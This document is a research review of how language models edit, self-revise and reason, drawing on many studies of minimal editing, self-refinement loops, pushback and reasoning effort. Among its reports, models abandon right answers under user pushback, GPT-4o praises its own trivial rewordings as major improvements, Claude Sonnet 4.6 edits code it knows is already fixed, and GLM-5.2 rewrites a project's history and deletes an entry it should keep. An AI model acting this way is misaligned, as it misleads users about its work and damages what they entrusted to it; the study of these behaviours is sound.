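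These tasks restructure whole documents, which is harder than polishing a paragraph. GPT-5.4 also did much better on shorter documents. After 20 edits, it preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), compared with 59.9% in documents ten times as long. A single pass over a 200-word abstract should therefore be much safer. Newer models are probably more reliable too, since OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but each further pass still adds some risk.

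### How often human editors leave text alone

Professional editors are a useful comparison because they too are under some pressure to show that they have done something. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) uses translations from English into 54 languages that a second person then edited. The human editors changed 42.8% of the passages on average, or 52.2% in the analysis that compares them with language models. The six models changed between 87% and 99% of the same drafts.

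Some of the human editors may have missed faults. Marmonier and colleagues also scored the results for errors against the editors' final versions, with lower scores being better. The untouched drafts scored 3.02, and only one of the six models, Gemma 4 31B, improved on that, scoring 2.76 at its best. The other five made the drafts worse on average. The comparison favours the untouched drafts because the editors worked from those same drafts, and all six were open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, most of the models' extra edits don't seem to have fixed faults that the human editors missed.

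The models and the human editors also chose different passages to change. The human editors were slightly more likely to revise a translation that followed the English too literally, while the models were slightly more likely to revise one that read naturally. Both tendencies were weak, but the models' tendency is the opposite of what an editor should have, since an editor is supposed to find awkward sentences.

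*Seeing Like an AI* (2024) compared how models and Wikipedia editors revised the same passages to make them neutral. The models made 13.9 changes on average, and the editors made 3.8. The models usually removed what the editors had removed, but they also made many other changes.

### The case for rewriting

Many people who ask for help with a text want more than corrections. Someone applying for a job in a second language may be glad to lose their own style, and a scientist may prefer a formal register to a personal one. They may be asking for the changes that van Nuenen measured. A prompt that permits only minimal edits would serve them badly, because it leaves correct but awkward sentences unchanged.

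Some evidence suggests that heavier editing can produce better text overall. *RLDE* (2026) compared GPT-4, now an old model, with an editor trained to make small changes and preserve meaning. GPT-4 made more unnecessary edits (22.1% against 12.4%) and preserved meaning less well (4.5 out of 5 against 4.9), but it scored slightly higher on overall quality (4.6 against 4.4).

Readers' preferences also depend on who does the rewriting and what the text was like before. For *Can AI writing be salvaged*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired professional writers to edit 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, which had many flaws, including clichés and needless explanation. Expert readers largely preferred versions edited by other experts, though automatic editing also showed promise. This supports rewriting weak text, but it is little evidence about rewriting text that a person has already finished.

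Writers seem content with heavy help from a model, even when they notice that their work has lost something. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but were about as satisfied with them. Their satisfaction may not mean that the essays expressed what they thought, since the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. About half of those with access used the model mainly for information or advice and wrote most of the text themselves. Their essays resembled those of people who had no model, and the two groups rated their own essays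 about equally for creativity and voice.

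## Do assistants stop when asked to keep improving?

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave a model a single request and examined what it changed. But a user can send "improve it" again after every reply, and a developer can build a loop that does so automatically. Each round gives the model another chance to say the work is finished.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models write and repeatedly revise their own *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Each model decided when to stop.

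### Six models revise their own instructions

Every run started with an empty system prompt. The model drafted a prompt, tested it by talking to a copy of itself that followed the draft, and noted the results. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. Most runs that the model did not end this way continued to the limit of 20 versions.

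In each run, Stroganov either gave the model no goal, told it to make itself happier, or told it to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. In all three cases, Stroganov also told the model it was free to stop. Stroganov ran each model three times on each task, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Runs in which it declared the prompt finished | Average number of versions | Drafts discarded | Test conversations per version |
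|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

The two Claude models stopped in every run, mostly within three versions, while GPT-4o stopped in 11%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit to see whether it would eventually stop, and the model was still revising at version 101.

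Claude Opus 4.5 adopted 25 of its 88 drafts. In one run, it stopped after trying 19 scenarios and finding no clear failures to fix. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts. A model that rates nearly every draft as an improvement will rarely have a reason to stop.

Still, a model that discards drafts or tests its work may not stop. Gemini 3 Pro discarded a far larger share of its drafts than Grok-4 but stopped less often. Reusing old test questions can show whether earlier gains have lasted, and Grok-4 did this more than any other model, but it never stopped when its task was to improve itself.

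Stopping also depended on the task. Across the five models, 83% of runs ended with the model stopping when it had no assigned goal, compared with 39% when it had to improve itself. Claude always stopped, so the difference comes entirely from the other four models.

| Task | All six models | The four models other than Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned goal | 15 of 18 runs stopped (83%) | 9 of 12 |
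| Become happier | 9 of 18 (50%) | 3 of 12 |
| Become better | 7 of 18 (39%) | 1 of 12 |

When Gloaguen and colleagues told coding agents that they could leave working code alone, the agents did so much more often. In Stroganov's experiment, every model had permission to stop, but the four non-Claude models almost never used it when the task was to become better. Permission may therefore count for little when the main instruction is to improve something. (The contrast may be a little exaggerated, because a technical limit cut off Grok-4's three improvement runs after 18 or 19 versions.)

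These models also kept going in different ways. GPT-4o's prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words, but around 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Grok-4 kept most of its text and added to a list of values. Gemini 3 Pro gave itself new identities, going from "Strategic Thought Partner" at version 5 to "Insight Engine" at version 20. A length limit would have restrained Grok-4's additions but not GPT-4o's rewording.

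### Were the new versions any better?

GPT-4o described its fiftieth version of the prompt as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. This version had the same eight sections as the one before. GPT-4o had replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and made similar changes to other labels and adjectives.

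Stroganov checked whether such changes affected a model's answers by auditing the runs in which models had to improve themselves. He had the model answer a question it had used to test a new version, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. The audit left out Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available.

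| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably distinguish the answers before and after any of its 20 audited changes. This fits the idea that it was only rewording its prompt, but the result may reflect GPT-4o's judging just as much. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, and its two verdicts disagreed all 20 times. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so its choice must have depended on an answer's position. A better judge might have found differences, and Stroganov acknowledges that the audit measures only whether a model can perceive a difference in its own answers.

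GPT-5.1's new versions were worse in 8 of 18 comparisons and better in 3. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and as a judge it often chose the shorter, more focused answers from the old prompt. But with only 11 clear verdicts, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time.

Claude's results look better, but most of its wins came from the first version, which was compared with having no system prompt. After that, the two Claude models made only three changes between them in these runs. The audit tested those changes in six comparisons: two came out better, two worse and two no different. That is too little evidence to show that Claude stopped at the right time. It may have recognized that further changes wouldn't help, or it may just be quicker to call something finished. Nobody made Claude continue to check whether it had missed any improvements.

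The models also accepted their own test results without question, which leaves them exposed to the optimizer's curse. Stroganov searched 631 explanations, test notes and declarations from the improvement runs and found no mention that an apparent gain might be due to chance.

Three runs per model and task is a small sample, since one different result changes the stopping rate for that task by 33 percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently. (Stroganov also discloses that Claude helped to write the paper.)

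Revising a system prompt is also a poor test of how a model would edit a user's draft. The model was revising its own text, so it had no author's voice to preserve, and nobody was waiting for changes. With the grant abstract, the researcher's request adds pressure to edit, but the funder's rules also provide a standard, which Stroganov's models had to invent.

### Can models improve their own answers?

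Earlier research tested whether self-refinement helps at all. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues had models criticize and rewrite their own output in *Self-Refine*, and reported gains on several tasks. Later that year, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often fail to improve their reasoning without good external feedback, and may make it worse. The two papers mostly studied different kinds of task. There are many ways to polish a reply or speed up a program, but once a model has a sum right, changing the answer can only make it worse.

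*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 harder problems, including law essays, humanities questions and mathematics. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against a checklist of about ten requirements for each problem. The models could revise up to four times. In one condition they had to find the faults themselves and could stop at any point, and in the other they were told which requirements they had missed.

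| Model | First answers that met every requirement | Fifth answers, without feedback | Fifth answers, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The models could fix most faults once they were told about them, but they rarely found faults on their own. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the complete checklist while revising, 75.8% of its final answers met every requirement. When models received feedback on only half of the requirements they had missed, they fixed those and made little progress on the rest. The results with feedback are a best case, because the feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for marking, and few writers could list everything their reviewers will look for.

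Most models stopped by themselves, typically around the third or fourth answer, even though more than two thirds of the answers were still incomplete. GPT-4o had the opposite problem when it wrote 101 versions. A model that can't identify what is wrong with its work may stop too soon or keep changing things that don't matter.

Lee and colleagues also tracked how DeepSeek-R1's revisions changed the right and wrong parts of its answers. The percentages below appear to be of individual checklist requirements rather than whole answers, since only about 8% of its answers met every requirement.

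| Revision | Stayed right | Stayed wrong | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer to second | 42.7% | 53.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Second answer to third | 25.0% | 47.8% | 19.1% | 8.1% |

The first revision changed little. The second broke 43% of the correct answers and fixed about 14% of the incorrect ones, so the share of correct answers fell from 44.1% to 33.1%. Someone who looked only at the first revision would have missed this drop. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first answer and checked its work far less.

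A freer format seems to make this kind of damage more likely. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models on the same questions in two forms, multiple choice and written answers. In both forms, most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds of self-correction. With multiple choice, the models rarely abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one. With written answers, they corrected more mistakes early on, then increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Editing a draft is more like writing an answer, because the model can introduce something new in every round.

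Repeated revision without outside feedback can work if something limits the damage from bad revisions. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), small models solved each mathematics problem eight times, criticized and corrected every solution over four rounds, then voted on the final answer. On 500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 29.4% right by voting on unrevised solutions and 58.0% by voting on revised ones. Individual corrections were unreliable, but the vote filtered out many of the bad ones.

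The revised version used far more computation, and Bilal and colleagues didn't test whether using the same amount for extra first attempts would have worked as well. Voting also requires a computer to tell when two answers match, as it can with numbers. Eight versions of an abstract will all be different, although a program can compare their individual edits, as Goto and colleagues did for grammar.

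### Stopping when the tests pass

A loop that revises computer code can get outside feedback by running the program. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) tested very small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 164 short programming problems. One model wrote a program, a computer ran it against the problem's tests, and a model revised it using the error message. McAndrews compared a loop that stopped as soon as the program passed the tests with one that always continued for three rounds.

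| Models | Solved at first | Solved within three rounds, stopping at a pass | Working programs broken when revision continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, revised by Llama-3.2-3B | 69 | 99 | 43 of 69 (62%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, revised by itself | 76 | 93 | 33 of 76 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, revised by itself | 132 | 136 | 19 of 132 (14%) |

Forced revision broke more programs than it repaired in eleven of twelve cases (four set-ups over three rounds) and broke as many as it repaired in the other. These counts come from single runs, but averages over five runs confirm the gain from revising with early stopping. Llama-3.2-3B solved an average of 76.6 problems on its own and 94.0 when it revised with early stopping.

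Early stopping looks especially good here because the tests that ended the loop also decided whether a program counted as correct, so the loop couldn't go on to break a correct program. In ordinary software, a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, so a loop may stop before fixing a bug. But forced revision does damage in either case, which is a good reason to keep the version that passed.

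The models also repaired programs more often when the feedback was more specific. On these problems, they repaired 50% to 67% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, which the error message identifies exactly. They repaired only 4% to 24% of programs that ran but gave a wrong result, where the message shows that something is wrong but not why.

McAndrews saw no such benefit without tests. In a small preliminary experiment on written text, with Claude as the judge, a group of models working together lost to a single model in 26 of 30 comparisons. That system wasn't a simple revision loop, so the result is only weak evidence about editing. Much larger models probably also break fewer working programs, as the specialized coding model did.

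A test suite gives a loop something like Simon's aspiration level, because it defines what is good enough, so the model doesn't have to recognize it. For the grant abstract, only some of the funder's rules, such as the word limit, could end a loop this way.

### Old mistakes in the conversation

A loop usually keeps earlier attempts in the model's *context*, the text it can see when it answers. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that this can make the next attempt worse. A wrong draft pulls later answers towards similar mistakes, an effect they call *contextual drag*.

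They tested 11 models on problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Each model tried the problems from scratch, and again with a wrong solution in its context and an instruction to check that solution first. These are the results on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | Right answers from scratch | Right answers with one wrong draft in view |
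|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |

Stronger models lost much less, and on some other sets of problems GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing.

To see what the models took from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program can compare the structures of different solutions. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were structurally closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were, so the models seem to have reused parts of the failed approach even when they didn't copy its answer.

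Even when told that the draft was wrong, the models still did clearly worse in most tests than they had from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B also did worse after correctly rejecting the draft itself, although the Nemotron models largely recovered in the same situation. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas taking a vote over more independent attempts raised it. Removing the wrong drafts, rewriting them, or training models to start again after rejecting one helped, but none of these fully restored performance.

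Someone who dislikes an assistant's rewrite may therefore get a better result by pasting the original text into a new conversation than by asking for another try in the same one. The evidence comes from puzzles and mathematics and may not carry over to prose, but starting over takes only a few seconds. Correct drafts, however, generally helped the models, so contextual drag is no reason to withhold a good abstract from an assistant that is going to check it.

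### Users who ask again

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the requests in a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked for refinement. Many such requests give no detail. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) compares specific instructions with vague ones such as "This code can be better. Improve it." A user who writes this has already said the code can be better, so a model that replies "no change needed" has to contradict the user.

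In *write better code*, Woolf (2025) repeatedly sent Claude the request in the title. Given a million random numbers, the program had to find the difference between the largest and smallest whose digits add up to 30. In the software developer Simon Willison's summary of the results, Claude found real ways to make the program faster, but some rounds introduced new bugs, and the code often became more elaborate in the style of large corporate software, which Willison (2025) calls "enterprisey". The technology news site The Decoder reports that Woolf's simple follow-ups at first brought only small gains, while detailed instructions made the code much faster straight away, but with a higher risk of bugs.

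The code kept getting faster after the first working version, so a model that refused to continue would have missed real improvements. This was one small program, though, and speed is easy to measure. If the user had needed the answer only once, the first version would have been good enough and the extra complexity a nuisance.

"Are you sure?" seems like a better request because it asks for a check instead of a change. *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out that a model can respond by keeping or abandoning a right answer, or by correcting or keeping a wrong one. A model that always changes its answer is as unhelpful as one that never does, because in both cases the response doesn't depend on whether the answer was right.

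*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models were much more likely to abandon a right answer under pushback of this kind than to correct a wrong one. The pushback included plain doubt, appeals to authority and emotional appeals. A Qwen model changed 41.8% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones. For a Llama model, the rates were 43.1% and 14.0%. By the break-even formula in Zhang's paper, pushback at these rates raises accuracy only if a model was initially right less than about a quarter of the time.

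Part of such a change could come from asking again, since models don't always give the same answer twice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of the user's opinion by comparing a neutral request for a final answer with one that adds the opinion. In one example, the model kept its verdict of "acceptable" after the neutral request. When the user added, without giving a new argument, that they had thought about it and were fairly confident "this was wrong", the model changed its verdict to "wrong".

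When an assistant says a text needs no changes and the user doubts it, the user learns little from whether the assistant backs down. Suppose the assistant calls a grant abstract ready, the researcher asks "are you sure?", and the assistant produces five edits. The edits could fix faults it overlooked, or it may have taken the question as a request for changes. The researcher would learn more by asking it to check that the sample sizes agree, or to name any sentence a non-specialist would misread.

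When a user repeats "improve it", another general rewrite is unlikely to help if the assistant has already failed to find the fault. Models in *RefineBench* did much better when they knew what was missing, so asking the user which part seems weak is probably more useful than writing another version.

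## Does longer reasoning produce more restraint or less?

Many models can also reason before they answer, which lets them reconsider their work before the user sees it. A larger reasoning budget could make an assistant more restrained, by giving it time to confirm that a draft is sound, or less restrained, by giving it time to think of changes. In mathematics, long reasoning sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones. In the two direct tests on editing code, however, the amount of reasoning mattered less than the wording of the request.

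### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

A model often keeps reasoning after it has reached the right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls this "verbose" overthinking if the final answer is still right, since the extra reasoning was merely wasteful, and *harmful overthinking* if the final answer is wrong. For example, one model counting the bricks in a picture first reached the right total of six, then reasoned that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side and answered five.

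To find out when a model first had the right answer, the researchers split its reasoning into steps at the line breaks. They cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer immediately. The harmful overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which at least one of these early answers was right but the final answer was wrong. These are the results for two text models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

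| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right with full reasoning | Right if stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the harmful overthinking rate, which runs from 20% to 33%. Much of the reasoning was also unnecessary. Qwen3 averaged 373 steps on the AIME problems, and stopping at the first right answer would have cut the average to 30. Even so, full reasoning beat no reasoning in every row.

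Nobody can use the last column as a method, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. It also counts lucky guesses. A model that switches among the four options of a GPQA question for a hundred steps will probably land on the right one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if guessing were the explanation, models would lose right answers most often on multiple-choice questions. They found the reverse in five models that answer questions about images. Among questions that a model got right at some stage, it lost the right answer on 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones. So guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it probably inflates the rates for GPQA.

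The researchers also had another model classify what went wrong in 4,842 harmful cases. The models mostly misread the picture or drew a conclusion that didn't follow, like the coding agent that found a bug already fixed and then imagined another one. Arithmetic was not the most common cause for any model on any test.

### Making a model reason for longer

"More reasoning" can mean several things. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes extending a single line of reasoning from sampling many complete answers and from searching among partial ones. Most research on overthinking concerns a single line of reasoning, which researchers often control by *budget forcing*. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the end marker when the model tries to finish and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. To shorten it, the software inserts the end marker once the model has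 reached its budget.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used this method on three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was tested on school mathematics problems from GSM-8K. As its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3%, but by 15,980 tokens it had fallen to 70.3%. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models and on two harder sets of problems.

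Ghosal and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified picture, answers lie along a line, and the reward is highest at one point and falls away on both sides in a bell curve. The model's answers form another bell curve. If *d* is the distance between the two centres, *s* is the standard deviation of the answers, and the reward curve has a standard deviation of 1, the average reward is

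1 / √(2π(1 + *s*²)) × exp(−*d*² / (2(1 + *s*²)))

Here are some values of the formula for a model whose typical answer is 3 units off and for one whose typical answer is already the best:

| Spread of answers, *s* | Average reward, typical answer 3 units off | Average reward, typical answer already best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

Some extra variety helps when the typical answer is wrong, because a few answers land near the best one, but too much variety scatters them away from it. If the typical answer is already the best, any extra variety makes the results worse, and a finished draft is more like this second case.

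The researchers checked part of this explanation by measuring how much the smallest model's answers varied, and they did vary more as the researchers added more "Waits". They call the early improvement an illusion because the model hasn't become better at reasoning. That seems too harsh, since users still get a right answer more often.

### Where the turning point comes

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for the point where more reasoning starts to do harm. They gave two larger models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems, and tracked each change of answer as the budget grew. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, harmful changes (right to wrong) overtook helpful ones (wrong to right) at around 7,000 tokens, with 60 harmful and 55 helpful changes from that budget upwards. For s1-32B, the crossover came at about 5,000. On MATH-500,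 whose problems are graded by difficulty, the crossover came at about 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest.

These counts don't fit the accuracy figures in the same paper. From 8,000 tokens upwards, Zhou and colleagues count 61 harmful changes and 43 helpful ones for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A net loss of 18 answers on 60 problems should lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, but they report a rise from 53.8% to 54.9%. Reported accuracy peaked at 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell by 0.9 points, or about half a problem. It's therefore safer to conclude that the gains shrank to almost nothing than to rely on the figure of 7,000.

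### Tasks that reward a short answer

Some tasks are best done by ignoring most of the prompt. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes several such tasks, built to find cases where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as *inverse scaling*. One task is to count your fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also contains up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, but the answer is always two. A second version uses irrelevant Python snippets instead.

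The researchers studied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" condition, they used a token budget and phrases such as "think harder" to ask for more or less reasoning. In the "natural" condition, they let each model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
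|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both conditions | Stable when controlled, slight decline when natural | No such decline when controlled, but fell from 70% to 30% when natural, with five distractions |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% when controlled, and by less when natural | Improved when controlled, mixed when natural | Roughly stable in both |

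The Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions but tended to be misled by a familiar framing. When the irrelevant material made a trivial question look like a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractions, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognize. A request to "fix this bug" might similarly mislead a model by making sound code look like a familiar kind of task.

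On a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to abandon sensible assumptions in favour of plausible but irrelevant factors. A few worked examples largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues also report that all the models had trouble with logic puzzles when they reasoned for longer, but that accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM-8K. Ghosal's small model lost 17 points on GSM-8K, so that decline probably had more to do with the model's size and how heavily it was forced to keep reasoning than with the problems.

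In their reasoning on the counting tasks, the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions and tried to use everything in the prompt. A similar habit may affect editing, since an assistant that treats every sentence of an abstract as something to act on would find it hard to leave the abstract alone. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily distracted.

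### Is forced reasoning a fair test?

Budget forcing adds the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning after the model has decided to stop. This doesn't normally happen, so budget forcing may show only that it's unwise to overrule a model's decision to stop. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) found some support for this in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*. Adding a single "wait" lowered 55 of 64 quality scores across eight models, and they concluded that a model's own stopping point carries useful information.

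Zhou and colleagues answer the objection with 312 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Accuracy was lower for longer answers too. But models write more on harder problems, and most of these problems were hard, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. Gema's natural condition is better because it compares answers to the same question. Even there, a model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake.

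Varying the effort setting avoids most of these problems. Many models now let users choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high, and the model still decides when to stop. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these levels in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on mathematics, science questions and two sets of coding-agent tasks.

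Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks at extra-high effort that it had solved at high effort, and solved five that it had failed. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. This is only weak evidence that higher effort does harm, because each agent attempted each task only once per level. Also, when the researchers ran a further set of tasks four times, such failures were about as common as expected by chance.

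For these newer models, the evidence that overthinking is wasteful is much stronger than the evidence that it is harmful. On tasks that a model solved at every reasoning level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on one set of programming tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest levels, it took an average of 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest.

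Other studies of effort settings report mixed results. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) concerns words such as "here" whose meaning depends on context. Accuracy fell when Claude Opus 4.6 went from high to maximum effort, and at one effort increase each for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.2 improved between its top two levels. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the average share of GPT-5.5's references that passed verification across 1,000 papers rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort.

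### Effort and restraint in code editing

Correct answers to set problems are only indirect evidence about restraint. FixedBench tests restraint directly, because the reported bug has already been fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on it at four effort levels, with only the bug report as the prompt.

| Effort | Correct no-change answers |
|---|---|
| Low | 61.5% |
| Medium | 63.3% |
| High | 64.3% |
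| Extra-high | 65.8% |

The rate rises at every step, but by only 4.3 points in total, and each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect (*p* = 0.083), but their test used only the order of the four figures. Two of the 24 possible orders, steadily rising and steadily falling, are perfect trends, so the lowest *p*-value possible was 2/24, or 0.083. The test therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, and a small real effect remains possible.

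It would have to be small, however. The main FixedBench experiment also ran GPT-5.4 mini at extra-high effort with the same prompt, and it scored 60.5%, below the low-effort figure here. Permission to change nothing raised the rate to 88.5%. The researchers conclude that more deliberation doesn't overcome action bias, because the model needs to be told that leaving the code alone counts as success. That fits their finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes recognized that a bug was gone and edited the code anyway. Extra reasoning may help a model notice that work is finished without making it more likely to stop.

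Zhu and colleagues compared the size of repairs made by models with and without extended reasoning. The figures below are average excess edit distances, where zero means a repair was as small as the minimal one.

| Model | Default request, without reasoning | Default request, with reasoning | Preservation instruction, without reasoning | Preservation instruction, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
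| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

(GPT-5 can't switch its reasoning off completely, so its figures compare minimal with high effort.)

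Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3 slightly more restrained with either request, and it hardly affected how much GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 changed. With the default request, GPT-5.5's repairs were no larger with reasoning, but they added more branches and nesting, which makes the code harder to follow.

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 both made larger edits when they were told only to fix the function, and smaller edits when they were also told to keep the original code. Perhaps reasoning helps these models pursue whatever goal they infer from the request, whether that is making the code more robust or preserving it. This would also explain why permission to stop mattered so much in FixedBench. But the other models in the table don't show this pattern, so this is only a plausible guess.

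High effort can also produce a damaging edit. In one of the Terminal-Bench tasks that Sun and colleagues examined, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a project's files. Its lower-effort attempt passed. At maximum effort it took more checking steps, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed an entry it should have preserved.

### From mathematics to drafts

A model usually has to find the right answer to a mathematics problem before it can abandon it, so reasoning can help a lot. A model given a finished draft has the right answer from the start, so the turning point should come earlier, as it seems to on easy problems. The higher rate of harmful overthinking on free-form questions supports this, because editing allows even more possible answers than those questions do.

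Reasoning about a draft doesn't have to change it. An assistant can consider ten rewordings of a sentence, reject them all and return the original. Whether it does depends on how well it compares each rewording with the original. The more rewordings it considers, the more it tends to overrate the one it rates highest, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

Translation is the closest of these tests to ordinary prose. Li and colleagues had Qwen3 models translate texts without reasoning and then revise their own translations. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, revising without reasoning often left the translation no better or made it worse. When the models reasoned for 500 or 1,000 tokens, their revisions scored consistently higher than the originals. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, improved its translations without reasoning, and adding reasoning brought no further gain. The originals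 were quick first drafts with room for improvement, and another model did much of the scoring. The experiment shows that reasoning can make revision safer, but it didn't test whether a model would leave a good translation alone.

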